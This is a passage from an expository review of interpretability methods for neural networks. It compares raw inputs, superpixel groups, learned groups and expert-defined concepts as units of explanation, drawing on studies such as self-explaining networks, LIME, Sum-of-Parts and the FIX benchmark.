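# Concepts, prototypes and expert-defined features as units of explanation for neural networks

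## What a unit of explanation is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, set during training by repeated small corrections on examples. An explanation of one of its predictions is usually a list of items, each with a number for how much it mattered. The unit of explanation is the kind of item on the list. For a photograph, it might be a single pixel, a patch of the picture, a named property such as "curved beak", a resemblance to a stored photograph, or a pattern that emerged inside the network during training.

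An image classifier is a network that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as 200 species of bird. It receives each colour pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) scaled its bird photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers per photograph.

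A neural network has hidden layers between its input and its labels. Each hidden layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) examines the classifier GoogLeNet, in which some activations rise when the picture contains a floppy ear or a dog's snout, although nobody programmed the network to detect ears.

An importance score measures how much an input or an activation contributes to the output. One simple method, used in the same article, multiplies an activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. The most familiar display of these scores is the saliency map, a heat map over the pixels of an image. Pixels are a doubtful unit of explanation, since a pixel means little apart from its neighbours.

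### From a linear model to the general formula

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give a formula that leaves the unit open. They start from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

The x's are the inputs, the θ's are the weights, and θ₀ is a constant. A model of house prices might take floor area and age, with a weight of +3,000 per square metre and −500 per year. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why a person can read such a model:

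- The inputs have a clear anchor in observation: somebody measured the floor area.
- Each weight gives the direction and size of its input's effect.
- The terms simply add, so the effect of floor area does not get mixed up with the effect of age.

A pixel is also a measurement, since a camera sensor recorded it, but it has no meaning that anyone would reason with.

A linear model is too weak to tell bird species apart from raw pixels, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make it more flexible in stages. They first let the weights depend on the input, which gives f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where the raised T means to multiply matching entries of θ(x) and x and add the results. A large network computes the weights θ(x) separately for each picture.

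Letting the weights depend on the input does not by itself make a model easier to understand. For any network F, we can set θ(x) = F(x)·x/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. Then θ(x)ᵀx equals F(x) for every input except all zeros. The black box now has the form of a linear model, but its "weights" are only the input multiplied by a number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require that the weights stay nearly constant around each input x₀, and that small changes to the input there change the output at the rates the weights give, so ∇ₓf(x) ≈ θ(x₀) for x near x₀.

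Next they change the unit. In place of the raw input x they put h(x), a list of k scores:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ

The function h is the concept encoder. Each score is the degree to which some property, called a basis concept, is present, and θ(x)ᵢ is the relevance of concept i for this input. The argument for the change is that people do not understand pictures pixel by pixel. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give as examples of concepts strokes and, in medical images, the ruggedness, irregularity or elongation of tissue, which doctors look for first when they diagnose a tumour. Two inputs are now near each other when their concept scores are close, so two photographs of the same bird against different skies can be neighbours even if most of their pixels differ.

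The last step replaces the sum with a more general way of combining the terms:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

With several possible labels, each concept has one relevance per label, and the explanation normally uses those for the label that the model predicted.

Not every function of this shape qualifies as self-explaining. The 2018 definition sets five conditions:

1. The function g combines the products θᵢhᵢ additively, so that the effect of one never depends on the value of another.
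2. Raising any one product never lowers the output.
3. The relevances are stable. Around every input there is a neighbourhood in which the relevances differ by at most some constant L times the difference in concept scores.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of the input.
5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is then the whole set of k pairs, each a concept score with its relevance.

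A plain sum satisfies the two conditions on g. For stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the training objective, ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓh(x)‖, where J is the table of rates at which each concept score changes with each input. The penalty is zero when the output responds to the concepts exactly as a linear model with weights θ(x) would. This is stricter than the stability condition as worded, which requires only that some L exist. The disguised black box above has such an L around every nonzero input, provided F is an ordinary network without jumps in its output. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, note that later models in this framework depart from its gradient constraint. The formula alone therefore does not guarantee that relevances behave like local weights.

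The mathematics enforces the other conditions, but not the requirements that concepts be interpretable and few, which matter most to a human reader. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call these two requirements "application-dependent", meaning that the choice and number of concepts depend on the problem. That is reasonable in a general definition.

### A bird in three concepts

Suppose an invented classifier scores a photograph for the label "northern cardinal", using three concepts and a plain sum.

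| Concept | Score h | Relevance θ | Contribution θ × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| red plumage | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| webbed feet | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | | | **2.00** |

Relevance and contribution are easy to confuse. Webbed feet have a relevance three times the size of the beak's, but they barely change the total because the encoder detected almost no sign of them. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, report both quantities for each decision and call the contribution, θᵢhᵢ, the "effect". *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) uses "influence score" for this product, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it for θᵢ alone.

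Setting a concept's relevance to zero removes it from the explanation. Removing red plumage alone lowers the total from 2.00 to 0.20, removing the beak alone lowers it to 1.65, and removing webbed feet alone raises it to 2.15. Because the total is a sum, each removal changes it by exactly that concept's contribution in the table. The label changes only if another class then has a higher score. If the same photograph scores 1.20 for a sparrow, and red plumage plays no part in that score, removing red plumage changes the label from cardinal to sparrow. Removing a pixel is less straightforward, because one has to replace it with black or some average colour, which may not amount to absence.

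In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) carried out the same operation on a real concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from the concept scores alone. The weights from concepts to labels are the same for every picture, so the model fits the general formula with θ held constant. Their skin lesion classifier mistook one lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept to zero, the prediction changed to the correct label.

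The table doesn't show where the numbers in its first two columns came from. In the 2018 design, a neural network that receives the whole picture computes the relevance of 2.0, and in the experiments that network was always more complex than the concept encoder. Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge that their own model is opaque in the same way. A network also computes the score of 0.9. So this type of explanation accounts for the step from concepts to prediction, but readers have to trust the steps from photograph to concepts and relevances, or test them separately.

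### What makes a good concept, and where concepts come from

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose three requirements for concepts, as a reasonable minimum for a notion they regard as ill-defined.

Fidelity means that the concept scores preserve the relevant information in the input. The cardinal's three concepts would do this badly for 200 species, since plumage colour, feet and beak shape cannot distinguish one brown sparrow from another. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input. A model with both "red plumage" and "reddish feathers" could split one contribution of 1.80 into two of 0.90, making each look half as important as it is. Grounding means that a person can immediately understand what a concept is. "Red plumage" meets this requirement, but "unit 417" does not until somebody finds out what activates it.

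In their model, they pursue fidelity by training h as an autoencoder (a network that rebuilds its input from the scores), diversity by encouraging h to keep few concepts active, and grounding by showing the training pictures on which each concept scores highest. They concede that grounding is the most subjective of the three. The requirements also conflict, since a description that preserves more of the picture generally needs more concepts.

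The framework has held up better than the first model built on it. *Q-SENN* (2023), a successor, criticizes the 2018 model for lacking accuracy and applicability on datasets more complex than handwritten digits, but it keeps all three requirements and evaluates its own model against them.

The formula does not fix what h is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list these alternatives:

- With h(x) = x, the unit remains the single raw input.
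- With h(x) = Ax, where A is a table of zeros and ones, each unit is a sum over a chosen group of inputs, such as the pixels of one region.
- Experts can design the feature extractors in advance, as engineers do with image filters.
- With hᵢ(x) = ‖x − zᵢ‖, each score is the distance between the input and a stored example zᵢ, the prototype.
- Training can produce the scores itself, under constraints meant to keep them understandable.

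Raw inputs are a good unit of explanation when they are few and already mean something. Nowosadko and colleagues used them for a program that decides which base stations a phone should connect to. The program receives 13 readings, such as signal strength and the load on each station, and an engineer can easily understand an explanation in those terms. The readable model had an average return of 1.805 in simulation, against 1.803 for an ordinary neural network.

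The score in the prototype formula is a distance, so a high score means that the input is unlike the stored example, and a positive relevance means that this difference raises the model's output. To read the score as "the degree to which this is present", one must first convert the distance into a similarity.

### Basis size and explanation length

The condition "k is small" does not distinguish between basis size, the number of concepts in the model's whole vocabulary, and explanation length, the number of concepts a person sees for one prediction. The 2018 definition makes them equal because it counts all k pairs as the explanation. But they can differ greatly, since a model's builder doesn't have to show every concept for every prediction.

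De Santis and colleagues distinguish the size of a vocabulary from the length of an explanation. Their vocabularies held 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for a general collection of photographs. To measure length, they rank the concepts' contributions to one label for one picture by absolute value and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of the sum of the absolute values. They average this count over all pictures and labels, and compare models at an average of five.

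For the cardinal, the sizes are 1.80, 0.35 and 0.15, which sum to 2.30. The two largest sum to 2.15, or about 93.5% of the total. The explanation therefore needs all three concepts at a threshold of 95% but only two at 90%, so its length depends on the threshold someone chooses.

An older measure counts the nonzero weights per label instead. De Santis and colleagues object that keeping this count low limits the model's whole vocabulary as well as the size of each explanation. With three labels and an average of five nonzero weights each, the model can use at most 15 concepts in all. They give the example of a pineapple, which may appear peeled or growing in a field. The label needs concepts for both situations, although any one photograph involves only some of them.

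Work on prototypes makes the same distinction in different terms. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) separates the global explanation, which shows the full model, from the local explanation for a particular image, which is always a subset of the global one. In ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the local explanation is a single path through the tree.

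*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) measures both global and local size. Global size is the number of prototypes with at least one nonzero weight. Local size is the number of prototypes whose similarity to the picture exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity. Local size ignores the weights, so it includes prototypes that closely resemble the picture even if they contribute nothing to the predicted label. Two papers can both report "five per prediction" and mean different things. Only experiments on people can show how many units a person can actually use.

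### The image collections that recur

Most of the evidence on concepts comes from a few public image collections, especially a set of bird photographs called Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Crowdworkers marked the position of 15 body parts in each photograph and answered 28 questions about the bird's appearance, which yield 312 yes-or-no attributes, including 15 for belly colour.

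Research on concept bottleneck models rarely uses those labels unchanged. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the term, found them noisy because a single worker who was not a bird expert had described each photograph, and different workers called the same belly color red or rufous. It therefore took a majority vote within each species, gave every photograph of that species the winning answers, and kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

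This is the version used to compare most later models, and its labels can include features that are not visible in the photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show a photograph labelled with a leg colour although the legs are out of sight.

The other collections need less introduction:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
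- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck.
- ImageNet, in the version that researchers normally use, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- ISIC 2018 has about 10,000 training images of pigmented skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes.

Caltech warns on the official page for CUB, its collection of bird images, that CUB and ImageNet share images. A network trained on ImageNet may therefore have already trained on some of the bird images that researchers later use to test it.

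## Single inputs and groups of inputs

Setting h(x) = x keeps raw inputs as the units of explanation, which has advantages that are easy to underrate. The meaning of a measured input does not depend on an encoder that may have learned something else, and nobody has to label concepts. When the inputs are few and meaningful, like the 13 readings in the base-station program, people already discuss the problem in those terms.

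*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check this list against medical knowledge. The paper also mentions a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. In an explanation that uses the raw input columns, "patient ID" would be easy to notice, but a concept encoder could hide the same number inside a score with a harmless name.

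Words can also be raw inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

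Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used raw inputs for all their tabular data. On COMPAS, a set of demographic records labelled with risk scores for reoffending, their model reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Input-dependent weights can therefore improve on a linear model without any concepts.

### Noise and constant offsets

Pixels lack most of these advantages. An image has too many pixels, and people look for strokes, textures and shapes instead. Pixel explanations can also change even when the prediction stays the same.

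Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little random noise to an MNIST digit. The predicted probability changed by at most 10⁻⁴ (0.01 percentage points), while the heat maps from popular post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside, changed visibly. One digit is only an illustration, but their examples on other datasets show the same problem.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) removed even the small change in the prediction by building two networks that compute exactly the same thing from differently encoded images. The first network receives MNIST pixels between 0 and 1, and the second receives the same pixels with 1 subtracted, between −1 and 0. The networks differ only in the constants in their first layer, which compensate for the subtraction.

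A single artificial neuron shows the effect. Suppose it multiplies a pixel's value by 2 and adds 0. A white pixel has the value 1, so the output is 2. In the shifted encoding, a white pixel has the value 0 and the neuron adds 2 instead of 0, so the output is still 2. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the pixel, is 2 in both cases. "Gradient times input" multiplies this rate by the pixel's value, so it gives the white pixel an importance of 2 in the first network and 0 in the second. A black pixel's importance changes from 0 to −2. The importance has moved from the stroke to the background, although both networks give the same output for every image.

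Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients passed this test, as did two methods for finding the input patterns that excite a network. Gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients, which measures importance relative to a baseline image, passed with an all-black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform offset, integrated gradients failed with both baselines. They then made an offset from a hand-drawn cat, faint enough to leave the digit visible, and several methods produced a heat map of a cat as the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution passed with every offset because it estimates its reference point from the data.

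Some pixel methods passed, so the failures in this work are partly due to the method. This makes the work a weaker reason to abandon pixels than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest when they cite it. Concept scores can also be shifted without affecting the prediction. If we add 1 to every "red plumage" score and adjust the model's constant to compensate, the contribution θ × h changes while the prediction stays the same. Concepts have an advantage here only because zero can have an agreed meaning, such as "no red plumage", whereas the meaning of a zero pixel depends on how the image is encoded.

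### What the 2018 stability results compare

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured stability directly. Around an input x, they searched for the nearby input x′ that gives the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

This is the change in the relevances divided by the change in the units. Their model had much lower values than LIME, gradient methods and other alternatives, but this may not be evidence for concepts.

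Most of the advantage cannot come from using concepts. The paper's appendix lists h(x) = x for COMPAS and for the UCI datasets, a public collection of benchmark tables, so every method explained its predictions on those datasets in terms of the same raw inputs. The advantage must come from how the relevances were trained, and the paper's experiments point to the penalty that keeps the model locally linear. The model trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations for two people in COMPAS who differed only in whether the record listed them as African American.

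The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models learned their concepts, but on MNIST the version without the penalty gave highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of a digit. Adding the penalty lowered MNIST accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% to 98.7% at the strongest setting. It is hard to compare a concept model with a pixel method on this measure, because the concept model's ratio divides by a change in concept scores and the pixel method's divides by a change in pixels. A controlled test would keep the penalty and change only h, but the 2018 paper does not report one.

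### Adding inputs together

The next step up from single inputs is to group them. In the formula h(x) = Ax, each row of A is a mask that picks out one group. Take the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and two masks:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Mask 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The model now has two units with scores (3, 7) instead of four. With relevances of 2 and −1, they contribute 6 and −7.

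Grouping loses information, since the inputs (2, 1, 4, 3) also give (3, 7). That may be harmless for a table, where total spending can matter more than spending in each shop. The loss is serious for an image, because the sum of a region's pixels records only its overall brightness. A striped patch and a plain grey one can have the same score. Methods for images therefore use masks differently, to choose which regions the classifier receives without changing the pixels inside them.

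### LIME and superpixels

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is the best-known example. It works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. For a photograph, it proceeds as follows:

1. A standard segmentation algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME describes the picture by a list of ones, one per superpixel. A one means that the superpixel is present, and a zero means that LIME has greyed it out.
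3. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
4. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the label in question.
5. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
6. It selects at most K superpixels and fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from their presence or absence.

The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Suppose a picture has only two regions, a bird's head and the water behind it. The classifier gives "duck" a probability of 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with the head alone, 0.3 with the water alone and 0.2 with neither. A linear model fits these numbers exactly with a constant of 0.2, a weight of 0.6 for the head and a weight of 0.1 for the water.

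Real classifiers rarely fit a linear model so well. Unlike a self-explaining model, LIME builds its linear model afterwards to approximate the classifier, and the classifier does not use it to make the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME with K = 10 to a picture that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. The guitar was acoustic. The superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

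A single weight per region can still mislead when regions carry overlapping information. Suppose a classifier gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.9 when the bird's crest, its wing or both are visible, and 0.1 when neither is. Many methods use Shapley values, which average a region's effect over all combinations of the other regions. The crest and the wing then each get 0.4, the average of 0.8 when the other is hidden and 0 when it is visible. Yet hiding only one of them in the original picture doesn't change the probability. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes this point about redundant regions and adds the opposite case, in which a region becomes decisive only in a particular combination.

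### The choice of regions changes the explanation

LIME accepts regions from any segmentation algorithm. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of segmentation matters a great deal, though users often treat it as a technical detail. They trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions on invoices, budgets and forms. Two of their segmentations came from Quickshift and SLIC, common superpixel algorithms that group pixels by colour and position. The others used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a plain grid, or a combination of the two.

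| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |

Agreement is the correlation between region rankings from repeated runs on the same document, so 1 means identical rankings. For the insertion score, Telnoff and colleagues began with a black page and restored its regions from most to least important. The score is high if the classifier becomes confident after only a few regions are restored.

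The grid gave the most stable explanations, although it ignores the content of the page. It has only 16 regions, so LIME has few weights to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues filled the space around the text boxes with ever finer grids, agreement fell from 0.843 to 0.615. Stability is therefore weak evidence that the units are meaningful. The insertion score is better evidence, and the text boxes clearly did best on it, but the linear model over text boxes accounted for only a little more than half of the variation in the classifier's output.

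The choice of regions can also hide a fault in the classifier. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier research had shown that networks use these codes. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found that, with text boxes, the code was the most important region in 15. With SLIC, it was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes, because they selected the 15 documents by that method's success. Still, someone who checked only the top few superpixels would have missed the code in most of these cases.

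Photographs have a similar problem. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares heat maps on a few pictures and finds that SLIC joins unrelated pixels of similar colour and splits coherent objects. *ShapBPT* (2026) computes Shapley values over a tree of regions, in which large regions divide into smaller ones along the image's structure. In its small user study, 20 people preferred the resulting explanations, but their preference does not show that the explanations are correct.

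### Letting the model learn its groups

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proves that single inputs are sometimes inadequate, whatever weights they receive, and then trains a model to choose the groups itself.

A function that multiplies two inputs, each either 0 or 1, outputs 1 only if both are 1. Suppose an explanation assigns the inputs separate contributions, a₁ and a₂, and adds up the contributions of the inputs that are 1. It is wrong by |a₁| when only the first input is 1, by |a₂| when only the second is 1, and by |1 − a₁ − a₂| when both are 1. These three errors always add up to at least 1. If the explanation instead treats the two inputs as one group, with a contribution of 1 that counts only when both are 1, every error is zero.

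You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for a family of larger functions and calculate that the minimum error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also prove that a sum of m products needs at most m groups to reach zero error.

The result is more exactly a limit on the explanation, though they present it as a limit on the performance of models that use single inputs. With a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, the prediction for the complete input is correct, and the contributions are wrong only about what happens when an input is missing. A model whose relevances depend on the whole input can still predict perfectly.

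Their model, Sum-of-Parts, has three components. A group generator scores the patches of an image and makes several masks, each of which keeps the top 20% of patches. A backbone, here a large pretrained network that they leave unchanged, makes a separate prediction from each masked image. A group selector then gives each group a weight, and many of the weights can be exactly zero. The final output is

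f(x) = c₁·h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + cₘ·h(gₘ ⊙ x)

where gᵢ is a mask, ⊙ means to keep only the patches that the mask selects, and cᵢ is the weight. This has the shape of the general formula, but each h is now the backbone's prediction from one group and no longer the degree to which a property is present. Nobody labels the groups. The generator and selector learn from the correct answers alone.

On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%. You and colleagues also tested 14 other ways of building a prediction from parts of the input, and the best had 30.6%. The backbone on its own, with the whole picture, had 9.7%, so the readable sum made nearly three times as many errors as the network inside it. Accuracy stopped improving at about five learned groups, and with only two the error rate was 6 percentage points higher.

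A mask's shape could in principle reveal the label by itself, for example if the generator gave every beagle a mask of a particular shape. You et al. tested for this by training a second network to predict the label from the masks alone. It was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With masks from one gradient-based method, accuracy was 13.40%.

Weiqiu You and colleagues also applied the model to simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two quantities: Ω_m, the average density of matter, and σ₈, how unevenly matter is spread. Voids, which are large regions of low density, contributed 50.7% on average to the estimate of Ω_m, while clusters, which are small regions of high density, contributed 34.0%. For σ₈, the figures were 41.5% and 28.5%. The larger contribution of voids agrees with earlier work on such maps.

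The sum is exact, so we know how much each group contributed. But each group's prediction comes from the entire backbone, which remains opaque.

### Where the evidence lies, but not what it is

If the most important region in a photograph is a bird's head, the classifier may have used the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or a ring around the eye. These all lie in the same place, so an explanation made of regions cannot separate them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of superpixels can express the evidence for that label, because the colour is spread over the entire image.

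People can often supply the missing description themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, then showed the same pictures with LIME's explanations. Before the explanations, 12 people mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The study had no comparison group that saw the pictures again without explanations, but the change is large. LIME did not name the region's contents, but the region worked as an explanation here because it contained one obvious thing, which participants could name as snow themselves.

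Regions also don't correspond across pictures. Superpixel 12 in one photograph is unrelated to superpixel 12 in another, so we cannot ask how important it is for wolves in general. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) addresses both problems by describing every region. It extracts nested shapes from the image and assigns each one of eight sizes and one of six types: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. It then estimates a Shapley value for each shape. An explanation might be that a large elongated structure and a small circle supported the prediction. Because the vocabulary is fixed, we can add up the results over many pictures.

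In a study with 43 people, participants tried to guess the label from the parts of a picture that an explanation had kept. They succeeded 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, an older method that makes a blurred heat map from a late layer of the network. Although participants guessed slightly less accurately with MorphoSHAP, they chose it as the most interpretable explanation in 60.1% of trials, compared with 15.2% for Grad-CAM.

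The descriptions are also rather vague. "Large elongated structure" could be a beak, a branch or a leg. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that predictions of industrial zones in satellite images rely mainly on "complex" shapes, which is not very informative. They add that the method may work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture. The method goes some way towards describing what matters in an image rather than only where it is, but a name such as "curved beak" requires somebody to define the property first.

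### Do the groups match those that experts use?

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, test whether automatic methods find groups that specialists would recognise. They worked with experts on six datasets, two each from cosmology, psychology and medicine.

The score has three levels. First, a function that depends on the field rates each proposed group from 0 to 1. Next, every single input receives the average rating of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIXScore is the average over all inputs:

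FIXScore = (1/d) · Σᵢ (average rating of the groups that contain input i)

where d is the number of inputs. For the two medical datasets, the rating is the best overlap with any expert region, which they calculate as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose an expert divides four pixels into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a method proposes {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The method's first group overlaps best with {1, 2}, at 2/3, and its second with {3, 4}, at 1/2. Three pixels receive 2/3 and one receives 1/2, so the average score is 0.625. A trivial method that puts all four pixels in one group gets 0.5.

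The experts defined good groups differently in each field:

- In maps of matter, a good group consists almost entirely of voids or almost entirely of clusters.
- In telescope recordings of supernovae and other changing objects, it is a stretch of time in which the brightness at one wavelength follows a straight line, with few gaps in the data.
- In Wikipedia discussions rated for politeness, its words are close in meaning to one category of a politeness dictionary, such as apologies or gratitude.
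- In Reddit comments labelled with emotions, its words lie close together and near the circle on which a standard psychological model arranges emotions by pleasantness and intensity.
- In chest X-rays, it matches one of 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart or the left lung.
- In images of gallbladder surgery, it matches an organ or structure that surgeons outlined, such as the liver.

The X-ray regions came from a pretrained network, because Jin and colleagues found no dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines. High agreement on the X-rays is therefore partly agreement with another model.

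The table gives the scores for a single group that contains the whole input, for random groups, and for the best of the other methods. Scores cannot be compared between rows because each field has its own rating.

| Dataset | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 (clustering) |
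| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (SAM) |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. The scores look poor, but on two of the datasets they reflect the measure as much as the methods. For gallbladder surgery, a single group containing the entire image scored higher than SAM, a large segmentation model. Its score of 0.465 implies, by the overlap formula, that the largest expert region fills almost half of the average image, so a method can do well without dividing the image. For the maps of matter, random groups scored nearly as well as the best method. The rating counts every pixel of below-average density as part of a void, and only rare, very dense pixels as part of a cluster.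 Almost any group of pixels is therefore mostly void, which probably explains why the scores hardly differ.

On the supernova data, clustering scored 0.262, while the best fixed-length slices of time scored 0.056. On both language datasets, single words scored higher than phrases, sentences or automatic clusters. A word already has a meaning that experts can use, and joining it to its neighbours mostly diluted that meaning.

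## Concepts chosen in advance by experts or language models

People can choose the concepts for describing images in advance, since images are not already divided into words as text is. They can pick terms that readers of the explanation already use, then have a computer measure those concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider this ideal, and would learn concepts from data only when expert knowledge is not available.

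The case for choosing concepts in advance is strongest when a profession already defines its decisions in terms of concepts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist would have to translate an explanation in any other terms before checking it.

### Formulas written by hand

One way to obtain such a concept is to write a formula for it. Dermatologists teach an "ABCD rule" for spotting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, and a diameter above 6 mm. A simple formula for the second item uses the perimeter P and the area A of the lesion's outline:

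I = P² / (4πA)

A circle of radius r has a perimeter of 2πr and an area of πr², so I = 4π²r² / (4π²r²) = 1. A square with side s has a perimeter of 4s and an area of s², so I = 16s² / (4πs²) = 4/π, or about 1.27. The index doesn't depend on the shape's size and is never below 1. A notched border adds a lot of perimeter and little area, which raises the index.

*A machine learning approach to automatic detection of irregularity in skin lesion* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of this formula. A dermatologist judged 46 of 60 tumours to have irregular borders and 14 to have regular ones. With a threshold of 1.8, the formula's classification matched the dermatologist's for 42 of the 46 and 8 of the 14, or 83.3% overall. The improvement is modest, since calling every border irregular would have given 76.7%.

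The formula is exact, but it does not quite measure what a dermatologist means by "irregular". A smooth ellipse that is four times as long as it is wide has an index of about 1.86, so it would count as irregular. Ali and colleagues also report that the index responds more to fine texture along the border than to large indentations.

Measuring the perimeter is another problem. The researchers in the early test counted the pixels on the border. A diagonal step between pixels is about 1.41 times as long as a horizontal one, but both count as one pixel. If we turn a large square by 45 degrees, its index falls from 1.27 to about 0.64, which is lower than a circle's. For this reason, *Automatic Classification of Specific Melanocytic Lesions Using Artificial Intelligence* avoids formulas that depend directly on the perimeter.

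Researchers can add more formulas, but that makes the explanation longer. The review *Automatic Skin Cancer Detection Using Clinical Images* describes one study that used 34 features for border irregularity alone, including a "bulkiness index" and "bending energy". Each has a precise definition, but few dermatologists would say they reason with them.

Hand-designed features are still in use. In *MorphoNet*, Yao, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine 23 measurements based on the ABCD rule with features that a neural network extracts from the same picture. Their system separates benign from malignant lesions with 94.01% accuracy. It also learns a weight for each measurement, which they present as an explanation. But the classifier also receives the network's own features, so the 23 weights don't show how much of a prediction came from the border and how much from something the network found by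 itself. The measurements' names can also be misleading. "Diameter" is the lesion's length relative to the picture, so a small mole photographed from close up can have a larger "diameter" than a big one photographed from further away.

### Concepts defined by examples

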